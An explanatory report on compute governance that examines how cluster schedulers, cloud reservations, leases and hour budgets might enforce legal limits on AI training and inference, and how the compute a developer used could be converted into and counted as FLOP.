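# Limiting AI Training and Inference by Allocating and Accounting for Compute

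## What compute is and why people want to govern it

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on large groups of specialised chips. Compute is the computing work that those chips do or could do. In compute governance, a government or other authority tries to influence AI by tracking who has chips, deciding who may obtain them, or setting conditions on their use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made a detailed case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

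One form of compute governance would limit how long and at what scale a developer may train or run a model. Software in data centres already allocates chips to a user for a period, records what the user held and produces a bill. Whether such software could support a legal limit depends on what the chips do and who controls them.

### Chips, speed and work

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding big grids of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA leads the GPU market. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

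A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Total FLOP measures how much computation has been done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 5 petaFLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for its Blackwell Ultra GPU on numbers stored in 8 bits. The peak rises to 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, because shorter numbers are easier to process. NVIDIA's figures for a full rack imply a peak of about 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU at 16 bits.

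Product sheets often list an even higher number, which applies only when many of the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The sheet for the H100, an older NVIDIA chip, lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, but NVIDIA halves this in a footnote for ordinary calculations, which leaves about 2 petaFLOP/s. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI measures other chips in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's ordinary 8-bit peak by that of the H100. One Blackwell Ultra counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

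No task keeps a chip at its peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a task achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Blackwell Ultras, using 8-bit numbers, at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. At 20 per cent utilisation, the same work takes 116 days. The number of accelerator-hours (one accelerator held for one hour, busy or idle) doubles, but the FLOP total stays the same.

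A single chip at 40 per cent would need almost 1,600 years, so developers use clusters, which are groups of many computers with accelerators, networked to work on one task. NVIDIA sells Blackwell Ultra in racks of 72 chips. Each chip can send about 0.9 terabytes a second to others in its rack, but only about 0.1 terabytes a second over the network between racks. Each chip draws up to 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips, so the 10,000-chip cluster needs about 28 megawatts.

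### How training and inference occupy a cluster

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection and software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce the errors. The software splits this work across thousands of chips, which work through each step together and exchange results before the next. A pre-training run therefore needs all its chips at once, connected by fast links, for weeks or months. One failed chip can stall the rest, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state that they can resume from.

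Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and a checking program or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, so a reinforcement-learning run is a form of training that includes inference. This inference can take up much of the cluster's time. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that such enhancement typically needs much less compute than pre-training. Developers have since built reasoning models with long reinforcement-learning runs, so this is no longer a safe assumption.

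Inference for customers makes looser demands on a cluster than training does. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A company serves millions of people by running many independent copies, which it can add or remove as demand changes. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the clusters also differ outwardly, since those that serve customers need constant internet traffic, whereas training clusters typically read data stored on site.

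Inference, the compute used to serve users, takes a large share of the total. Sastry and colleagues cite a past estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on final runs alone would have left most of the company's compute unrestricted.

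### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The companies best known for AI models often own few chips. The table gives estimates, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, of how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
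| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta; some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's supply, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest likely goes to smaller developers, openly released models, and uses such as the systems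 that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

OpenAI reportedly rents compute mostly through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Competitors also rent to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has some 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It can also be unclear which company should be counted as the user of some compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, though including them might raise it by about a quarter. Anyone counting a developer's inference has to decide whether to attribute such work to the developer or the cloud provider.

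### Why compute looks governable

The case for governing compute starts with its link to AI capability. Over 13 years, the compute used to train notable models grew 350 million-fold, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for this growth because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and parameters increase. Sastry and colleagues conclude that whoever can see and restrict large amounts of compute can influence the most capable systems. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone with a copy can share it.

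They argue that compute has four properties that make it a better target. It is detectable, because large-scale work needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, in chips and operations per second. Its supply is concentrated, because very few suppliers make the chips.

Of the features that make compute governable, concentrated supply has held up best. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a small number of factories still produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of firms supply the memory and lithography machines needed to make them. But the same paper judges new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chip design is also less of a bottleneck than manufacture, since Google gets around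 three quarters of its compute from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. NVIDIA's sales are also becoming less concentrated among its largest customers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its data-centre sales to hyperscalers rose 71 per cent on the year to $60.1 billion, while those to other cloud companies, industry and enterprises rose 195 per cent to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

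The largest users of compute have become easier to detect because their data centres have grown. OpenAI's had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Yet Epoch AI's public map of large AI data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and its estimates for China omit smuggled chips. Faster hardware also gives observers less time to notice a run. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips and a peak of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 8-bit training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would pass 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Satellite images might well reveal the building, but not which computations ran there during those days.

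Excludability depends on who controls the compute. A cloud company can disconnect OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, but Google and SpaceXAI control their own and would have to disconnect themselves. A cloud company also has a financial reason not to disconnect a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year.

The claim that people can easily measure, report and verify compute needs the most qualification. It is fair for the capacity of a known set of chips. Outsiders who do not know the set estimate capacity much less accurately. In the table, the top of the range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom. The compute actually used is even harder to measure, and Sastry and colleagues themselves note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that the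 main policy instruments assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

### Three uses, and the objections

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute in governance. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI. Cloud companies might report their largest users, for example, or governments might keep an international register of chips. The second is allocation, which means steering AI by changing who gets compute. A state can give academics time on public clusters or, more ambitiously, hold a reserve of chips and use it to speed up or slow down progress. The third is enforcement, which means responding when rules are broken or making them harder to break. For example, chips could be designed to form fast connections with only a few others, or a training run could be blocked until several parties approve it. The 19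 authors differ widely on which of these measures would be desirable.

They argue that rules on deployment are not enough on their own. Once a model exists, its users or a thief can copy it, and a copy runs on so few chips that nobody can reliably find it. Large training runs are easier to find. By the same reasoning, any compute limit on inference would reach big commercial services but miss small deployments.

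Critics object that licences for large-scale compute would shield incumbents from competition and concentrate power, and that reports to regulators would become targets for espionage. Another problem is that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the resources needed for any given capability. Some specialised models already need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as using more compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will still come from the few developers with the most compute. That is a good answer to concerns about the most capable models, but a limit set at a fixed number of operations becomes less effective every year at preventing a fixed level of dangerous capability.

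### Allocation, accounting and caps

People who run clusters use "allocation" more narrowly than Sastry and colleagues do. For them, an allocation specifies who may use which chips and for how long, such as 10,000 Blackwell Ultras for 30 days. Accounting measures how much the user then consumed, in accelerator-hours or FLOP. A cap is a limit on consumption that the user may not exceed, or may exceed only with permission.

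The 30-day allocation comes to 7.2 million accelerator-hours. In that time the chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at peak 8-bit speed, or 5.2 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent utilisation. If the user can do the work in 4-bit numbers, the theoretical maximum triples. An allocation therefore limits how much computation the user can do, but only accounting can show how much they actually did.

Suppose a regulator caps a training run at 10²⁶ operations. If the cloud company keeps accounts but cannot withdraw the chips, it will see the developer exceed the cap while the run continues. If it withdraws the chips on day 30 but keeps no accounts, nobody can tell whether the run was in its first month or its fourth, and the developer can resume from the last checkpoint on another cluster. With allocation and accounting but no cap, the cloud company is just renting out chips, as it does today.

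Heim and colleagues have already proposed part of this regulatory use. They suggest that know-your-customer checks, which require a company to establish who its customers are, could draw on chip-hours, chip types and network layouts, since cloud companies already have these data. Making an allocation expire when a run reaches a legal cap would go further. The idea that existing cluster software could do this is an inference from how that software works. Engineers wrote it to keep expensive chips busy and to bill accurately.

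## How a cluster hands out compute and takes it back

A scheduler is the software that decides which job gets which machines in a cluster, when, and for how long. A job is a program plus a request for the machines to run it on. Slurm, a scheduler developed by the company SchedMD, comes from scientific supercomputing. Kubernetes started at Google as a way to run online services. It is becoming the machine-learning community's usual choice, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024), which describes a public British supercomputer.

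One scheduler can manage both training and inference. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes DHinfra.at, an Austrian cluster for humanities research where Slurm allocates chips both to researchers' own jobs and to the jobs that serve models. *Kant* (2025) presents a scheduler based on Kubernetes, already used by several clusters, that places training and inference jobs on the same cluster. A limit in the scheduler can therefore apply to either kind of work.

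### From request to end

Suppose a developer wants 20,000 accelerators for a day to train a model. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators each, so the job needs 2,500 machines. The developer sends Slurm a script that specifies the number of machines, the running time and the account to charge.

Slurm first looks up the user's association, a database record that combines a cluster, an account, a user and sometimes a partition, which is a named group of machines. If administrators have turned enforcement on, a user with no association cannot run anything. Slurm then compares the request with the limits set for the user, the account, the partition or the quality of service (QOS), which is a class of jobs with its own rules. These limits can conflict. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* gives the example of a user whose own record allows 4 running jobs but who may run 20, because the partition's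 QOS allows 20 and takes precedence.

A request that passes these checks joins a queue. Slurm ranks the waiting jobs by a priority score, which usually rises as a job waits and falls if its account has recently used more than its share. Small jobs can run on idle machines while a large job waits for enough machines to become free.

A pre-training job that needs 2,500 machines can't do useful work on half of them, so Slurm starts it only when all 2,500 are available. Kubernetes was slower to support this. It traditionally places Pods, its smallest units of work, one at a time, so two large jobs can each end up holding half a cluster while waiting for the other half. To prevent this, operators add software that places either all of a job's Pods or none of them. Google Cloud customers can request machines that are added all at once when they become available, or one by one.

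The scheduler may take machines back from a running job to make room for more important work, which is called preemption. Slurm gives a preempted job no grace period unless an administrator sets one. Otherwise the job ends when the program finishes, somebody cancels it, or its time runs out. When time runs out, Slurm sends the program a signal to stop and, by default, kills it 30 seconds later. Users who need longer to save their work can ask for an earlier signal.

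Kubernetes has a similar object, also called a Job, which runs to completion and then stops, according to Kubernetes' *Jobs*. The setting activeDeadlineSeconds stops a Job that runs past a deadline. Buildkite's *Long-running jobs* explains that the company's software sets this deadline to six hours for the Jobs it creates, but the operator can raise it. A service that answers users, by contrast, has no natural end, and Kubernetes normally replaces its Pods when they fail.

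The main limits on time and quantity look like this in the two systems.

| What the limit covers | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Time of one job | MaxWallDurationPerJob: Slurm refuses a request for a longer job | activeDeadlineSeconds: Kubernetes ends the Job at the deadline |
| A group's simultaneous use | GrpTRES: new jobs wait until the group gives up resources | ResourceQuota: Kubernetes refuses new Pods above the quota |
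| A group's cumulative use | GrpTRESMins: Slurm kills running jobs and starts no new ones | No built-in equivalent; operators need extra software |

TRES stands for trackable resources, which include processors, memory and GPUs. "Wall" means wall-clock time, so a wall limit counts the hours that pass, whether the chips are busy or idle.

### Leases

A wall-clock limit is a simple form of lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They wanted a central file server to ensure that no workstation used an outdated local copy of a shared file.

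In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program file. During those seconds it can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server lets nobody change the file unless the workstation approves. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change without having to reach the workstation.

A short lease needs more frequent renewal, while a long one means a longer wait when something goes wrong. Suppose a workstation reads a file R times a second and holds each lease for t seconds. It needs one renewal for every 1 + Rt reads, so leasing cuts the traffic to 1/(1 + Rt) of what checking at every read would produce. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864, so a 10-second lease removes about 90 per cent of the traffic, and longer leases remove little more.

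On a cluster, the length of the lease determines how much work a developer can still do after somebody decides not to renew it. With 20,000 accelerators, a one-day lease allows at most another 480,000 accelerator-hours, a one-week lease 3.4 million, and a 90-day lease 43.2 million. Renewals add much less overhead here than they did on a file server in 1989, since even a daily lease requires only 365 decisions a year. Short leases would therefore suit a regulator, provided it could make a decision every day.

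Gray and Cheriton assume that participants may crash but do not cheat, and that their clocks are reasonably accurate. A holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired. A scheduler avoids this problem because it keeps the time itself and can kill the job. But a developer who administers the scheduler can change the clock, the term or the rule, and leases were not designed to protect against that.

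### Cloud reservations with an end date

Cloud companies already lease out large groups of chips. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells Capacity Blocks for 1 to 14 days, or in whole weeks up to 182 days, according to *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. In June, AWS began selling the blocks in its regions for US government customers, with the same six-month maximum (AWS 2026). Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler has two modes. In flex-start mode, machines start when capacity becomes free and run for at most seven days. In calendar mode, customers book start and end dates up to 90 days apart.

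| Reservation | Longest term | Largest size | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 182 days | 64 instances per block, 256 in total | AWS terminates the instances |
| Google flex-start | 7 days | Depends on quota and free capacity | Google stops or deletes the machines |
| Google calendar mode | 90 days | 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPU chips per request | Google deletes the reservation and stops or deletes the machines |

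AWS's limit of 256 instances (rented virtual machines) covers all the accounts in a customer's organisation on any one date, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The largest GPU instances contain eight GPUs, so a customer can hold about 2,000 GPUs under this limit. If these were Blackwell Ultras running 8-bit calculations at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 182 days. That is less than the 10²⁶ operations at which the revoked US order required a report. But the limit has little effect on the largest developers, because they rent far more chips through long-term contracts.

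A Capacity Block ends at 11:30 Coordinated Universal Time on its last day. At 10:50 AWS automatically warns customers so that they can save a checkpoint, and at 11:00 it starts to shut down whatever is still running. It spends the remaining half hour, which it does not charge for, cleaning the machines for the next customer. UltraServers, which are groups of instances with especially fast connections, need a full hour. A customer who misses the warning loses only the work since the last checkpoint if that checkpoint is stored somewhere other than the machines that AWS wipes.

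Customers can extend an AWS Capacity Block any number of times, up to 182 days in total, if AWS has the capacity and receives payment, according to AWS's *Extend Capacity Blocks*. If the payment does not clear within 12 hours, or by 35 minutes before the block ends, the original end date stands. Google's calendar mode is stricter, since customers must accept automatic deletion and cannot modify a request after Google approves it, according to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*.

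Both AWS and Google let customers continue a project after their time on the chips runs out. After a Capacity Block expires, AWS advises users of its batch-job service to set up a new reservation and attach it to the same queue of jobs. Google lets customers restart a stopped flex-start machine if they have enough quota. The expiry date frees the chips for other customers, and a customer with a saved checkpoint can resume work as soon as it finds other chips.

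### Ninety days in 90 jobs

The main weakness of any limit on the length of a job is that a developer can split a long training run into shorter jobs. Suppose a run needs 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, on a cluster where no job may last longer than 24 hours. The developer submits 90 jobs. Each one loads the last checkpoint, trains for almost a day and saves a new checkpoint before its time runs out. Slurm lets the user submit the next job in advance and have it start when the previous one ends.

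The developer loses very little computing time to the limit. If each changeover takes 10 minutes, the 89 changeovers take about 15 hours, or 0.7 per cent of the 90 days. The developer knows exactly when each job will end and can save its work just before. If it saved only once an hour, with no final save, it would lose half an hour of work on average at each changeover, or around two more days in total.

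Stopping and resuming jobs is routine. *Rubick* (2024) describes a scheduler that speeds up training by changing a job's resources mid-run. It has the job save a checkpoint and exit, then restarts it in the new configuration, without changes to the model or the training framework. *Network Contention-Aware Cluster Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a scheduler that works on top of Slurm, interrupting jobs to reduce network congestion and later resuming each from its latest checkpoint. The designers of Isambard-AI likewise treat periodic checkpoints and restarts as a normal way of running long jobs.

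A 24-hour limit can slow down a user on a shared cluster, because each new job may have to wait until other users leave 20,000 accelerators free. A developer with its own cluster doesn't face this delay.

Ninety days is a realistic length for a large run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that, without regulation, a developer gains nothing by training for longer than about four and a half months, because a shorter run that starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. The paper assumes that each year the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37, the efficiency of pre-training algorithms by a factor of 3 and spending on frontier training by a factor of 3.5.

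The bound can be derived as follows. Let g be the combined growth rate, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three factors:

g = ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5 ≈ 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 ≈ 2.67 per year

A run of T years that must finish on a certain date has to begin T years earlier, when conditions were worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g, or 0.375 years (4.5 months). If regulation slowed progress and halved g, the best length would double to nine months. Rules that slow the field would make very long runs more attractive, and a limit on the length of single jobs would not prevent them.

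To enforce a limit on the whole run, somebody has to recognise the 90 jobs as one piece of work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that compute accounting could help catch customers who train a model in consecutive parts under different accounts or with different cloud companies. The same method would apply to consecutive jobs under one account, where the records are much easier to combine.

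### Budgets of hours

A cumulative budget avoids the problem because it applies however many jobs the user divides the work into. Public supercomputing centres have long used such budgets. A research group applies for time, reviewers assess the proposal, and a successful project receives a number of hours to use by a certain date. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, for example, awards hours on the department's largest machines for a year at a time. A project stops when it runs out of hours or reaches the end date, unless the centre grants more time.

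Slurm can enforce both conditions. The administrator creates an account for the project and sets GrpTRESMins to the budget in minutes. When the project has used that amount, Slurm kills its running jobs and doesn't start new ones. On the end date, the administrator can delete the project's associations, which cancels any jobs still running or waiting.

Suppose the 90-day run has a budget of 10 million accelerator-hours, or 600 million GPU-minutes in Slurm's units. The 20,000 accelerators use 480,000 accelerator-hours a day, so the budget runs out on day 21. The whole run needs 43.2 million accelerator-hours, so the developer has completed less than a quarter of it by then. The developer would get no more work out of the budget by running shorter jobs or using a smaller cluster. With 10,000 accelerators, the budget would last almost 42 days but cover the same amount of work.

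A Slurm budget limits a project's total compute only if the administrator turns off the decay of recorded usage and any periodic resets. Slurm was designed to share machines fairly over time, so by default recorded usage decays with a half-life that the administrator can set, normally seven days. If a project uses r accelerator-hours a day and the half-life is h days, its recorded usage rises towards a ceiling of r × h / ln 2. For this run the ceiling is 480,000 × 7 / 0.693, or about 4.8 million accelerator-hours. Recorded usage never reaches the budget of 10 million, so the run can continue indefinitely. The same happens with any half-life below about 14 days.

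Administrators must also choose what Slurm does near the end of the budget. In the normal mode, it starts a job whenever some of the budget is left, and kills the job if the budget runs out. In "safe" mode, it starts a job only if the budget covers the job's full running time, and then lets it finish. Under this budget, safe mode would start a 20-day job but never a 90-day one. Safe mode wastes less work, but its drawback for a regulator is that Slurm will not kill a job that has already started, even if the administrator lowers the limit while it is running.

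Limits on particular types of chip can have gaps too. In an example from SchedMD, a user is limited to one GPU of the Tesla type. If the user requests two GPUs without naming a type, Slurm does not apply the limit and may allocate two Teslas. Administrators can prevent this with a small script that rejects requests without a type. The type matters because chips differ so much in speed. At 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, 10 million accelerator-hours amount to about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s and 7.2 × 10²⁵ on Blackwell Ultras. A budget in hours would therefore have to specify the chip or count hours on faster chips at a higher rate.

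### Who can change the limit

These controls work only if the administrator wants the limit to hold. Slurm applies the limits in its accounting database only if an administrator turns on a setting called AccountingStorageEnforce, which is off by default. The same setting has an option, nojobs, that stops Slurm from keeping accounts of jobs at all, according to the manual that Canonical distributes with its version of Slurm. Administrators can also raise a budget with one command, which takes effect immediately, or create a QOS with a usage factor of zero, so that its jobs add nothing to the recorded total.

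Such exceptions have ordinary reasons. A research centre may have an urgent project, or a company may have a product to finish. Matthews (2018), in *How to Override partition or QoS limits for specific user/account pairs*, asked SchedMD's support staff how to exempt "users who are special" from a time limit that applied to everyone else. Slurm has a flag that lets jobs in a chosen QOS exceed a partition's time limit.

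At a public supercomputing centre, research groups use compute hours that other people allocate, and they cannot give themselves more. When a developer rents from a cloud company, the cloud company controls when the reservation ends, but the developer usually runs its own scheduler on the rented machines and can change any limit there. If the contract lasts for years, its end date is too distant to affect a single training run. At a developer that owns its cluster, such as Google or SpaceXAI, its own staff decide whether to renew an allocation, and its managers can overrule them.

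A limit that the developer can remove can still stop a forgotten run, and it forces the developer to decide at regular intervals whether to continue. If the developer keeps the records, they may show who extended a run and when. But such a limit cannot hold the developer to a promise it no longer wants to keep unless somebody outside the company controls the renewal or at least learns of every change.

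### Stopping by default and stopping on command

When an allocation expires, the run using it ends unless somebody has renewed the allocation, so stopping the run doesn't depend on anyone issuing a shutdown order. Schedulers support both expiry and shutdown orders, but administrators have to know which commands affect running jobs. If they lower a limit in Slurm, running jobs normally continue and only later jobs face the new limit. If they delete the association, Slurm cancels its jobs at once. Lowering a quota in Kubernetes also doesn't affect what is already running, according to the project. To stop that work, the administrator must suspend or delete the Job, which removes its Pods.

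A command can stop computation without waiting for a lease to expire, which matters if a regulator discovers a danger on the second day of a 30-day lease. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the capacity to shut down dangerous systems rapidly. It describes this as relatively straightforward while the systems are confined to data centres, and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. A command still depends on someone noticing the danger, having the authority to act and reaching an operator who obeys.

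Expiry needs none of this when a job stops, so it works even when nobody is paying attention. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working unless they are regularly authorised, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places. This argument applies only partly to schedulers, because an owner who would ignore an order to stop could just as easily extend the job. Expiry in a scheduler protects against delay and neglect, but against defiance only where someone other than the developer controls the scheduler or the reservation.

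Stopping by default also causes mistaken stops. A late payment ends a Capacity Block that the customer wanted to extend, and a slow regulator could end a harmless training run the same way. The damage to training is modest if the developer has a recent checkpoint, though thousands of expensive chips may sit idle in the meantime. Stopping an inference service does more harm because its customers are cut off immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a less abrupt option, in which a chip whose licence expires can fall back to a simple and restrictive set of rules. A scheduler could similarly reduce an expired allocation to a small number of machines, although the paper does not discuss this.

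Expiry and early revocation work well together. *AI-Paging* (2026) describes a prototype that uses leases to connect users to AI services over a network. When a lease expires, the controller removes the network rules that direct traffic to the service. It can also revoke a lease early, for example after a policy change or when it detects abuse. If the service moves to another location, the controller activates the new lease before ending the old one, so users stay connected. Because leases can follow one another without a gap, frequent expiry need not disturb a service, but short leases alone would not reduce the amount of inference either. A limit on the number of chips the service may hold at one time would reduce it.

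Several authors have proposed permission to compute that expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to a time-limited allocation. Under its proposal, a national regulator or treaty body would set quotas in FLOP and issue licences to chip operators. An operator that had used up its quota would have to apply again, and the authority could refuse. The chips themselves would enforce the quota, so manufacturers would first have to build that ability into new hardware.

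None of these proposals relies on ordinary scheduler jobs or cloud reservations expiring, so the idea that regulators could use expiry to limit compute remains an inference. AWS, for example, already keeps a Capacity Block extension pending until the customer pays, and it could also wait for a regulator's approval. The regulator would have to judge each request against the total compute the run had already used, since otherwise the developer could split the run into as many approved periods as it needed.

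## How the compute used is counted

A cloud company's records show how many accelerators a customer held and for how long. To compare those records with a limit in FLOP, somebody has to convert chips and hours into operations. The usual formula is:

FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The number of accelerators and the time come from the scheduler or the bill, and the peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on the customer's program.

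### From chips to operations

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on H100s. For ordinary calculations with 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. The same speed appears in a worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). At 34 per cent utilisation, one chip performs:

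989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The run therefore needs about 38,000 chips, or 83 million accelerator-hours.

*Governing Through the Cloud* estimates in a footnote that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s, also for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The footnote gives no peak speed, but 60,000 would be right if each chip had a peak of about 630 teraFLOP/s, far below the 989 on the data sheet. At 989 teraFLOP/s, that many chips would need only 57 days, or 22 per cent utilisation over 90 days. The estimate is therefore more than 50 per cent higher than its own assumptions imply. A regulator that used it to decide which customers to watch would judge a developer with 40,000 H100s too small to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, although the developer could do so in 86.

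*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts typical utilisation in training language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes three times as many H100s at 20 per cent utilisation as at 60 per cent.

| Utilisation | H100s needed, 16-bit numbers | H100s needed, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
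| 20% | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| 30% | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| 34% | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| 60% | 22,000 | 11,000 |

Using 8-bit numbers halves the number of chips needed because it doubles each chip's peak speed. But utilisation is always measured against the peak for a particular number format. A chip that performs 336 teraFLOP/s is running at 34 per cent of its 16-bit peak but only 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak therefore gives twice the chip's actual speed.

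Training often mixes number formats. Multiplying large grids of numbers accounts for almost all of the work, so Erben and colleagues consider it safe to use the format of those multiplications and ignore the other formats. Counting is harder if a chip trains one model in 16 bits while it runs another in 8 bits, because the log records only one utilisation figure for the whole chip. In that case they recommend assuming the shorter format, which may overstate the total.

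The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Erben and colleagues recommend the same. They argue that precision only marginally affects the capabilities of models with the same FLOP total. With equal counting, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can use up a FLOP limit in half the time. US export controls instead rate a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so the H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision.

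### Allocated compute and measured compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes two kinds of estimate of compute use. A theoretical estimate starts from the machines the provider allocated to the customer, and an empirical one starts from measurements of the machines while they run.

For a theoretical estimate, the provider adds up the peak speeds of each machine's accelerators, then multiplies the total by how long the customer had the machine and by an assumed utilisation rate. It already has the data because it bills for machines by the second, hour or month. The provider can also use records of how the machines connect to work out which machines could have worked on the same task, and can check traffic in and out of the cluster for signs that machines elsewhere took part.

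The assumed utilisation causes most of the error. If the true figure lies between 20 and 60 per cent, an assumption of 34 per cent can be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Idle time adds to the error. If a customer reserves 38,000 H100s for 90 days but leaves them idle for 30, the estimate at 34 per cent utilisation will be 10²⁶ operations, although the chips performed only about two thirds of that.

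The paper treats the theoretical figure as an upper limit on what the customer could have used. That is true only at 100 per cent utilisation, at which the 38,000 chips would perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If the provider assumes 34 per cent, the figure is a best guess that a customer with efficient software can exceed.

An empirical estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, each of which has its own source of error.

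| Measurement | What it reveals | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters in the chip | How many instructions the chip executed | They include work that the customer later discarded |
| Traffic to and from the chip's memory | How fast data reached the chip, and so roughly how much it calculated | The number of operations per byte differs between programs |
| Traffic between chips and machines | Which chips worked together | It is only loosely related to the number of operations |
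| Power draw | How hard the chips were working | Power does not rise in proportion to speed, and moving data also uses power |

Performance counters come closest to a direct count, but reading them may require the manufacturer's software and privileged access to the machine. A provider can measure power and network traffic from outside the machine. It can improve the compute estimate based on power by first running known programs on the same type of chip, and it can combine several measurements.

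Even accurate counters give only an upper bound on the compute used for a particular piece of work, because the provider may not know which operations belonged to it. For example, training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The counters include both calculations, while the European Commission allows developers to leave out the repeated calculation.

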